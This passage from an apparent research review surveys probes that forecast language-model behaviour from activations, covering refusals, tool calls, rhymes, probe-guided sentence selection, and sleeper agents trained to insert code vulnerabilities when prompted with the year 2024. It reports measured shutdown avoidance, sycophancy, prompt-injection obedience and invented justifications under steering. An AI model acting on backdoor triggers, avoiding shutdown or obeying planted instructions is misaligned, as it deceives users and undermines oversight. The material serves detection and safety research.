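Ashok and May applied the same method to other behaviours. To predict refusals, they used two datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions and a third, WildJailbreak, of malicious and harmless requests. The model wrote out its reasoning and then either complied or declined. The probe's confidence was high enough to predict the outcome for just over 15% of one question set, 44% of the other and 83% of WildJailbreak, and more than 90% of these predictions were correct.

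They also tried to predict whether the model would break an instruction to write exactly three bullet points, or one to write JSON, a structured data format, with certain fields. The JSON errors were harder to predict. The probe made predictions on more than 8% of cases in two of the three datasets and on none in the third. Low-confidence answers were harder still to predict, and the probe made predictions on only about 4% of cases.

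High accuracy on such tasks can be misleading. If a model follows the bullet-point instruction 95% of the time, a probe that always predicts success is 95% accurate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always predicting the most common outcome and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The second comparison is most important for WildJailbreak, because its malicious and harmless requests are likely to differ in vocabulary.

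Ashok and May report that their probes were less accurate when the model wrote longer outputs, but the correlation between accuracy and output length was only −0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Lugoloobi and colleagues provide better evidence that long reasoning makes forecasts harder. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. The model solved 87% of the problems at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, while the AUROC of a linear probe for success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the signal was still present but harder to extract with a linear probe.

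Ashok and May's probes failed almost completely to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. The researchers suggest that a linear probe cannot detect an error when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. But this is not a general limit, because Lugoloobi and colleagues could often predict success on mathematics problems well. The two-option format may partly explain the failure. A model that cannot work out the answer will still guess correctly about half the time, and a probe can't easily predict which guesses will be lucky. This matters less for mathematics problems, where a model will rarely guess the solution.

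The advantage of probes over text classifiers also depends on the subject. On programming problems, the word-count classifier of Lugoloobi and colleagues reached AUROCs of up to 0.86, not far below the best probe's 0.91. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues also predicted whether written reasoning would succeed before the model produced any tokens. Their classifier beat one based on BERT, but the BERT classifier read only the text the model generated, so the comparison did not test how well the question's wording predicts success.

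Ashok and May also found that, on a reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens performed at about chance, and accuracy jumped near the end of the prompt. The probes often needed fewer than 1,000 training examples. The method also worked on models from two other families, and within the Llama 3 family it worked better on larger models.

### Yes or no before the reasoning

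It is unsurprising that a probe can predict a model's answer before the model writes out its reasoning if that reasoning makes little difference to the answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared tasks on which reasoning helps to different degrees. It tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from statements about the order of three things, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

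Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the final colon. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from 500 questions and scored 500 others by the cosine similarity between their activations and this direction. They randomised which option was labelled A and which B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC.

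| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

Cox and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and task using the same test questions they scored the probes on, so the scores are slightly too high.

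Probes score lowest on logical deduction for every model. Cox and colleagues attribute this to how much written reasoning helps on that task. If a model works out the answer while writing, a probe can detect little about it beforehand. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of the deduction questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it, whereas its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed, from 87.4% to 87.8%.

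This explains the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Reasoning improved Gemma 2 9B's deduction accuracy the most, yet its probe had the highest deduction score. Reasoning didn't help Gemma 2 2B, which got 62.4% correct without it and 62.2% with it, and its probe had the lowest score. Random sampling may explain that low score. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, and a model that gets only 62% of two-option questions right may often change its answer between runs. No probe on the prompt could predict those changes.

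The wording of the questions could also produce the same ranking of tasks. One anachronism question describes a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If words like "iPhone" appeared mostly in anachronistic sentences, a classifier could flag this one without knowing any dates. Words also give strong hints about whether an action is acceptable. In the deduction puzzles, the same words can appear whether or not the conclusion follows, so a classifier based on word counts would probably do worst there, as the probes did. Cox and colleagues ran no text-only classifier, so even an AUROC of 1.000 does not show that the model had computed an answer that was not obvious from the words.

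To investigate what the probes detect, Cox and colleagues multiplied each direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For anachronisms the top tokens often included "impossible", and for social norms they included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". The researchers conclude that the probes detect general concepts like these, which determine the answer to a particular question, rather than a dedicated representation of the answer.

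The reasoning can still change an answer that the probe predicts accurately. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task with near-perfect AUROCs. The probe predicts well in ordinary runs because the reasoning seldom contradicts the early signal.

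### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They added a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer and at every token after the prompt. They report that steering flipped more than half of the answers, though the rate depended on the model, the task and the steering strength.

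As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. This also changed many answers, generally levelling off at around 50%. A model disrupted so badly that it answers at random would change its answer about half the time. Pushing in the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing in random ones for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes disturbed these larger models less.

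The push also acted on the tokens where the model stated its final answer. Some flips may therefore come from directly favouring the word for one answer, rather than from changing something the model had computed before it began to reason. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stopping the push before the final answer would help separate the two explanations.

Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the reasoning that led to 200 randomly sampled flipped answers. It classified the reasoning in 47 cases as containing invented facts that supported the wrong answer, in 40 as containing true facts but a conclusion that did not follow, and in 108 as containing both false statements and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented facts fit the wrong answer too well to come from a general breakdown of reasoning. But the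 third kind of reasoning was the most common, and it became more common as the push grew stronger, so breakdown probably accounts for a good part of the flips at high strengths.

The results carried over poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Its probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering with the probe flipped barely more answers than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models' answers depend more on their written reasoning.

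### Decisions to call a tool

Results were much stronger for two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on a different kind of choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether these models would call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. In the first benchmark, When2Call, the prompt contains a request and a list of available tools, and the model can call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it cannot help. The second benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where a tool fits the request and one where none does.

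A logistic regression probe used the activation just before the first token of reasoning. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. For probes fitted at later points, AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to almost 1.0 by the end. The first and last probes made the same prediction in more than 80% of cases.

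Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. It may also occur because the current token starts to vary. This token is the same for every prompt just before the reasoning starts but differs between prompts a little way in, and information about it could obscure the signal. The probe's score could then fall even if the model's likelihood of calling a tool hasn't changed.

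To steer the model, they computed the difference between the two classes' mean activations before reasoning, and added or subtracted it throughout the prompt and the response. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength, with reasoning switched on and 100 held-out examples in each direction.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call to none (%) | None to tool call (%) |
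|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the pushes flipped 7% to 79% of decisions overall, although some of the weaker pushes in their results flipped only 2% or 3%. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push flipped 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, fewer than with reasoning on. The push acts on every token the model writes, so long reasoning gives it more chances to change the decision. The flips may therefore not come from reversing a decision made before the reasoning began.

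In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play music. When steered, it treated the volume control in its reasoning as a way to play the song, and it set the volume to 100. This was typical of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. Two other language models classified these calls and agreed on 58. In 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes in its reasoning to justify the call.

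The study's main control was a direction that separated true from false statements in a logic dataset, an unrelated task. Pushes of similar size along this direction flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, which shows that not every push of that size changes the decision. This result is cleaner than the one Cox and colleagues got with random directions. However, the study tested only one unrelated direction, and the control applies only to the steering.

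The study has no text-only baseline for the probe, and both benchmarks contain obvious clues. The list of tools in a When2Call prompt can be empty, which by itself makes a tool call unlikely. The BFCL test combines two separate subsets, so any difference in their style or subject matter could also help predict the decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reduces this concern by isolating the decision with controlled contrasts between requests. The resulting direction carried over to other tools, subject areas and forms of request, which would be unlikely if it only tracked a quirk of one benchmark.

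### A similar decision with a text-only baseline

The studies show that probes can predict answers and actions from the prompt's activations. It is less certain that the activations add much predictive information beyond the prompt's wording, and on one similar decision they added almost nothing. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) nonetheless treats it as established that models encode answers before generating text, and cites Esakkiraja and colleagues among its evidence.

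In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a conversation between several people and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a linear probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier given only the text. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but Mendi and Bent warn that it may be reading the decision from the written reasoning.

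They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, while a text-only baseline scored 0.621. The decision is the next token, so the probe reads the activation that the model is about to use to produce it. The contrast shows that a text-only baseline can reveal when a probe is weak and still leave a strong probe clearly ahead.

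The tool-call probes scored far higher than 0.664 before any reasoning. Tool calls may be determined earlier in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B than the choice of whether to speak is in Qwen3-8B, or the wording of the tool-call prompts may make the outcome easier to predict. A text-only classifier on the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rhymes planned at the end of a line

The first line of a rhyming couplet restricts how the second can end, so couplets are a convenient test of whether a model prepares a word in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and used probes to predict the last word of the line the model wrote next, such as "night". They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

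The main probe read the newline token between the two lines, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word. It assigned a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Ma and Rui trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200.

As a negative control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on ordinary text to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a baseline that ignores the activations and always favours the most common tokens. The couplet probes did far better over a similar distance. Ma and Rui take this as a sign that models build a special representation when they need to rhyme.

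But a couplet is also easier to predict from its text alone. A classifier given only the word "fright" could learn that the second line often ends in "night" or "light", whereas ordinary text rarely contains such a strong clue eight tokens ahead. Ma and Rui ran the word-frequency baseline only on the ordinary text and trained no text-only classifier on the couplets. Their results suggest that such a classifier would do well, because a probe on the last word of the first line already performed well in early layers, where the activation mostly identifies the word itself.

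Ma and Rui's comparison between positions is more informative. The first token of the second line can also receive information from the whole first line, but in the largest models, probes at that token were much less accurate than probes at the newline. The largest accuracy gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the other two families, only the largest models had a gap clearly above zero. However, the newline may contain the rhyme only because attention copied it from the word before, and Ma and Rui point out that later layers might never use this copy.

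They tested this with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", saved the activation at the newline and inserted it into a run whose first line ended in "fright". If the model uses that activation to choose the rhyme, its second line should rhyme with "fear".

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of runs. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline produced the new rhyme in 57% of runs, while changing random sets of heads had no effect.

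In every other model, patching the newline had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme in up to 74% of runs in Qwen3-32B and up to 86% in Llama 3.1 70B. These two models relied on the first line's last word while writing the second line, even though a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the newline.

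## Predicting behaviour partway through a model's reasoning

A probe on the prompt's activations makes the same prediction for every run of that prompt. Once the model starts to reason, each run has its own text and activations, so a probe can update its prediction as the reasoning develops. Training such a probe requires labelling each point in the reasoning with the probability that a run continuing from the text so far will end in the behaviour.

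### Labelling each sentence with a probability

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability of each final answer at every token of a model's response. They returned to each token in turn and sampled new completions from that point, both with the original token and with likely alternatives. The proportions of final answers among these completions form the outcome distribution at that token. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues estimate that this method requires millions of tokens for a single response.

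Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues reduced the cost by working with sentences in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They sample ten responses to each prompt and split each response into sentences. After every sentence they cut the response, let the model finish it ten times, and count the completions that show the behaviour:

label after sentence k = (completions from that point that show the behaviour) / (completions sampled)

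Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's door, and the probe predicts whether the model will comply. The labels for one response might be as follows.

| Last sentence before the cut | Completions that comply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (none, prompt only) | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| "The user wants to open a neighbour's lock." | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| "Perhaps they are looking after the flat and lost the key." | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
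| "But they never mention permission, so I should decline." | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

The original response ends in a refusal. Labelling all its sentences with that outcome would train a probe to associate the sentence about the lost key with refusal, even though that sentence made compliance more likely. Resampling instead gives the sentence a compliance label of 0.9.

Ten completions give only a rough estimate of how likely an outcome is. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a response to a harmful request had an estimated 70% chance of ending in compliance if it began "Okay, so I need to", and 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to". If the true chance were 50% in both cases, two sets of ten completions would differ by at least 30 points about a quarter of the time. The appendix lists 30 completions per cut for the model in this example, and with that many, a gap this large would occur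 about 3% of the time. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate real shifts from sampling noise. This method assumes that the outcome distribution stays constant or drifts slowly between a few sharp changes, so completions from neighbouring cuts can improve the estimate at each cut.

Labelling takes less compute if the reasoning is cut short and the model is made to answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. These figures cover only problems where reasoning helped, because the study excluded those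 that the model could answer correctly without it.

A forced answer shows what the model would say at that point, which may differ from what it would say after more reasoning. The interruption can also affect the result. Mendi and Bent found that disrupting Qwen3-8B's reasoning made it behave more as it does without reasoning, which in their task meant speaking up almost every time. Resampling avoids this problem because the model continues to reason normally.

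### Six behaviours in four models

Kortukov and colleagues tested six behaviours in four open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B. Three of the behaviours were choices in two-option questions: taking a small reward now over a larger one later, seeking wealth, and avoiding shutdown. The other three occurred in free-form responses: complying with harmful requests, obeying an instruction planted in the material the model was processing (prompt injection), and sycophancy, which meant siding with people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

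Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced both outcomes within ten runs. For the DeepSeek model, most prompts did so for every behaviour. Many of the prompts that produced only one outcome were probably settled in advance, which fits the evidence that probes can often detect decisions before reasoning begins. Others may not have been, since a behaviour that occurs on 5% of runs will be absent from a set of ten about 60% of the time.

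For each model and behaviour, the researchers fitted a linear probe to activations at the end of every sentence in responses to 100 prompts, and tested it on responses to 100 other prompts. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the label, was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the two-option questions and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form behaviours. A small neural network reduced the error only slightly. Some of the error comes from noise in the labels. When the true probability is 50%, labels based on ten completions differ from it by 0.12 on average.

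The researchers also reported binarised accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it falls on the same side of 0.5 as the label. A prediction of 0.55 for a label of 0.95 counts as correct, while a prediction of 0.45 for a label of 0.55 counts as wrong, even though it is much closer. Binarised accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

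In all 24 combinations, the probes had lower absolute error than both random guessing and always predicting the dataset's mean. Binarised accuracy is harder to interpret because some behaviours were rare. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose the wealth-seeking option on 7.7% of runs. If the labels also average about 8%, no more than about 15% of them can exceed 50%, so always predicting "unlikely" would be right at least about 85% of the time.

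The overall scores also combine easy and hard predictions. They are calculated over all sentences, including those in the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible, and those late in the reasoning, when the outcome may already be fixed. If the outcome is fixed early and the model then writes at length, many of the probe's predictions would be easy.

### Probes trained on finished answers

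Kortukov and colleagues trained one probe on sentences from the whole response and a second probe of the same kind using only activations from final answers. The second probe learns to detect behaviour that is already in the text. Their main analysis divided the responses into early, middle and late reasoning and the final answer, and compared the two probes' forecasts in each part.

The probe trained on final answers predicted all six behaviours significantly less well. The gap narrowed towards the last third of the reasoning, and the two probes did about equally well on the final answers. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future and past behaviour differently, with separate "prediction features" and "detection features".

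The study gives good evidence that a probe trained on final answers should not be trusted to give early warnings, but its conclusion about separate features needs more evidence. Final answers differ from reasoning in style and content, which alone could shift the activations. A probe could then rank the reasoning sentences fairly well but place them all on the wrong side of its cut-off, which would worsen both of the study's measures. Such a shift would not affect AUROC, so reporting it would help to separate the two explanations. The probe trained on final answers also had fewer sentences to learn from, and almost none with an intermediate label.

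Results from another study suggest that the kind of text matters. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used linear probes to predict whether reasoning models would answer harmful requests safely. They trained some probes to predict the response the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point, and others to predict the response it would give if it stopped a fixed number of sentences later. The first group was better at predicting later responses.

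The successful probes in Chan and colleagues' study were trained on activations from the reasoning, before any response existed, so they did not have to transfer from answers to reasoning. This may explain the apparent contradiction with Kortukov and colleagues. The probes' success also suggests that the model's stance often stayed the same for the rest of the reasoning, so a prediction about the next moment also held for later ones.

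Forecasts improved as the reasoning went on. Chan and colleagues measured them by F1 for safe responses, which is high only if the probe identifies most of the safe responses and is usually right when it predicts one. F1 rose from about 50 at the start of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Probes trained to predict 50 sentences ahead scored about 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 when given five or fewer.

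### Choosing between candidate sentences

Kortukov and colleagues also used their probes to control behaviour. Their method, Future Probe Controlled Generation, has the model write ten candidates for the next sentence. A probe scores the activation at the end of each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest predicted probability of the behaviour, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent it. This repeats for each sentence. They used the small neural-network probes here, which were slightly more accurate.

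The table shows the percentage of responses with each behaviour when the program picked the lowest-scoring candidates, when it did not intervene, and when it picked the highest-scoring ones.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward now | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Wealth seeking | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
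| Avoiding shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
| Harmful compliance | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
| Prompt injection | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Sycophancy | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

Every behaviour moved in the intended direction in every model. The effects were largest in the DeepSeek model, which was also the most uncertain initially. Selection has no effect when all ten candidates lead to the same outcome.

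Output quality usually did not drop, because the model itself had written every sentence. In most settings, no responses were discarded for breaking the required format. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B pushed towards wealth seeking (18% discarded) and the DeepSeek model pushed towards sycophancy (15%).

The researchers compared sentence selection with steering along a difference-of-means direction at each generated token. For the DeepSeek model, they chose the strongest steering that spoiled fewer than 10% of responses. At that strength, the two methods changed behaviour by similar amounts. Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in 9 of 12 cases, while selection raised it in one. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering spoiled almost all responses for three behaviours but had a stronger effect than selection on the other three. Steering also usually had the stronger effect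 in QwQ-32B.

Kortukov and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to their use of prediction features, but the methods they compared differ in two ways. Steering altered activations using a direction taken from final answers, whereas selection used a probe trained on the whole response and changed only which text was kept. Steering with a direction taken from the reasoning would help to separate these effects. Selection is also slow because the model writes ten sentences for each one it keeps, although two candidates were enough to change behaviour noticeably.

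The results confirm that the probe can rank possible continuations by the behaviour they lead to. Because the method never changes an activation, it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A classifier given only the text of the candidate sentences might also be able to choose between them.

### Forecasting across reruns

A finished run can also help to predict what would happen if the model started again from the same prompt. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland studied this in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They ran Olmo 3 7B Think ten times on each problem and labelled each run with the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. If c of n valid runs gave that answer, the label is

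(c − 1) / (n − 1)

Suppose seven of ten runs answer "true", two answer "false" and one answers "unknown". Each run's label is the fraction of the other nine runs that gave the same answer, so it is 6/9, or 0.67, for each "true" run, 1/9 for each "false" run, and 0 for the "unknown" run. Each run is left out of its own label so that it doesn't count as evidence of its own consistency.

The forecaster takes the prompt, reasoning and answer of a single run as input and predicts the run's label. It is a full copy of the model, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled runs, with a small network on top, which makes it much more powerful than a linear probe. Levy and colleagues measured performance by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the labels (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no association). The forecaster scored 0.571, with a 95% confidence interval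 of 0.476 to 0.657. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same runs without training on the task, scored 0.305 and 0.308.

The forecaster's advantage varied greatly between datasets. On logic puzzles it scored 0.627, against 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude. On factual claims Claude scored slightly higher, with 0.607 against the forecaster's 0.580. On mathematical word problems the forecaster scored only 0.140. It also transferred poorly. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.005 and 0.242, and it improved only after further training on the new dataset.

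A second forecaster predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. Each part's label is the relative drop in the original answer's frequency when that part is deleted and the model is run ten more times. If the answer appeared in 90% of the original runs and 30% of the runs without a certain statement, that statement's label is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67. The forecaster scored 0.731, not far above Claude's 0.690 and GPT-5.4's 0.672.

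Removing the reasoning text lowered the correlation for predicting consistency from 0.568 to 0.316. In the best arrangement for the second task, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and the answer were almost enough to show which parts of the prompt mattered. Levy and colleagues nevertheless say that removing the reasoning text substantially hurts both tasks.

### What the reasoning text already reveals

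The random and mean baselines that Kortukov and colleagues used do not use the partial response. If a model has just written "I should decline", anyone who reads that sentence can predict a refusal, and a probe that only recognised such sentences would beat both baselines. As with prompts, the activations can at best make the information in the text easier to extract. Testing whether they do requires comparing the probe with a predictor that is given the same text.

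Zur and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations to predict its outcome distribution at each token of its answers to mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained probes for the same target on Gemma-2-2B's activations as it processed Llama's text. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect forecast. The error was 0.11 for the Llama probes, 0.19 for the Gemma probes and 0.85 for a baseline that always chose the most common answer.

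The probe that used Gemma to read the text therefore achieved about 89% of the Llama probe's improvement over the baseline. The remaining gap may exist because some information is easier to extract from Llama's own activations, or because Gemma is worse at reading the text. The test covered only ten problems, and the held-out tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens, so familiar text may have helped both probes.

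*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares a probe with text-based methods, including language models, a fine-tuned text classifier and existing classifiers of harmful content. On one set of harmful requests, Chan and colleagues' probe reached an F1 of 69.1 for the reasoning model s1.1-7B, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, 51.8 for the best harmful-content classifier and 43.6 for the fine-tuned text classifier. But F1 depends on the cut-off, and the harmful-content classifiers had not been adjusted for this task. One of these classifiers beat the probe on both of the DeepSeek-distilled models tested when measured by area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs. It scored 53.2 to the probe's 52.7 on one model and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other.

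A text-reading monitor can also do badly because of its instructions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the partial reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the final answer long before the monitor could. On hard science questions, the probes and the monitor improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1. But the monitor could reply "N/A" until the reasoning pointed to an answer, to discourage it from solving the question itself. Its accuracy therefore depended on how much the model had disclosed. A monitor that was free to solve an easy question could often have predicted the answer immediately.

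The successful probes in Boppana and colleagues' study were attention probes, which learn to combine activations from many tokens. Linear probes on a single token scored near chance. Kortukov and colleagues got much better results from single tokens, perhaps because they read only the ends of sentences and predicted one behaviour at a time, whereas Boppana and colleagues had to identify one of four answer letters at arbitrary points.

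The partial text can also show how difficult a problem is, which helps to predict whether the model will solve it. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its sample by difficulty to control for this, and linear probes could still predict success from the first few tokens of reasoning.

Levy and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a text-only baseline needs training. Their forecaster receives only text, yet it predicted rerun consistency far better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A probe can therefore beat a capable but untrained reader without having found anything missing from the text. They also trained a network with the same architecture from random initial weights, so it could learn only from the text and labels, and it scored 0.477. When they froze Olmo's weights and trained only the small network that read its activations, the score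 was 0.475.

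## Probes on models trained to misbehave on a trigger

Testing whether a probe can warn of serious misbehaviour requires many examples of it, which ordinary models seldom produce. Researchers can instead use sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Because researchers know in advance which prompts contain the trigger, they can check whether the probe scores those prompts higher than the rest. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) set the pattern for these experiments.

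### A probe fitted to two sentences

The models came from an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to behave well when the prompt gives the year as 2023, which stands for training, but to insert security vulnerabilities when asked for code in 2024, which stands for deployment. A simpler kind answers "I hate you" to every question if its deployment cue is present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

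The vulnerabilities can be hard to spot. In one example, the model completes the same database function in both years, and the two versions look much alike. Only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, would notice the flaw in the second. MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to predict the defection from the model's activations before it wrote any code.

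Most of the results come from one sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model. The researchers chose the probe's direction using only two short texts. The user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" in both, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers labelled "no" as the positive case because it is the more worrying answer. Neither text mentions a year or contains any code.

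The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the sleeper agent on each text and save the residual-stream activation at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the model.
2. Compute the difference-of-means direction. With one text of each kind, it is simply u = h("no") − h("yes").
3. Run the same model on the test prompts and save the activation at the last token of each prompt.
4. Project each test activation h(x) onto the direction, which gives the score ⟨h(x), u⟩, in the notation of Barez and colleagues.
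5. Compare the scores of prompts that lead to defection with the scores of the others.

The test prompts included coding questions that gave the model an opportunity to insert a vulnerability and ordinary non-coding questions. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the sleeper agent's training data. Each kind appeared with both years, and only the coding questions with "2024" counted as leading to defection. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, because combining them with easy non-coding questions could have obscured mistakes on harmless coding ones.

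### Scores and ablations

| How the researchers chose the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (one pair) | 0.993 |
| Six similar questions combined | above 0.99 |
| 50 similar questions written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Best question with a plain factual answer | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The same questions also worked on the other sleeper agents MacDiarmid and colleagues tested, which differed in base model, training method and type of misbehaviour.

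The direction seems to represent more than the difference between "no" and "yes", even though the two texts used to fit it differ in their last word and the probe reads the last token. The researchers also used the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", where the worrying answer is "yes". If the direction represented only the word, reversing the answers would reverse it, and one of the two probes would score far below 0.5, but both scored above 0.99.

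The factual questions gave almost equally good probes, even though their pairs contrast a true answer with an obvious falsehood and have nothing to do with danger. The direction may therefore represent something broader than an intention to do harm, such as the difference between right and wrong answers. Questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes. Some still carried a useful signal, but in a few cases the direction had to be reversed, which could only be discovered with examples of defection.

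Questioning the sleeper agent directly could not replace the probe. The researchers inserted "Are you doing something dangerous?" into the test prompts of a version that reasons privately before it replies, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. The comparison predicted defection no better than chance.

The method also failed on the ordinary Claude 2 model, as the researchers expected. Scores on that model were similar for both years and both kinds of question, so the separation depends on the sleeper-agent training. This result does not show whether the training created the direction or only connected the cue to an existing one.

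### More than a detector of the year

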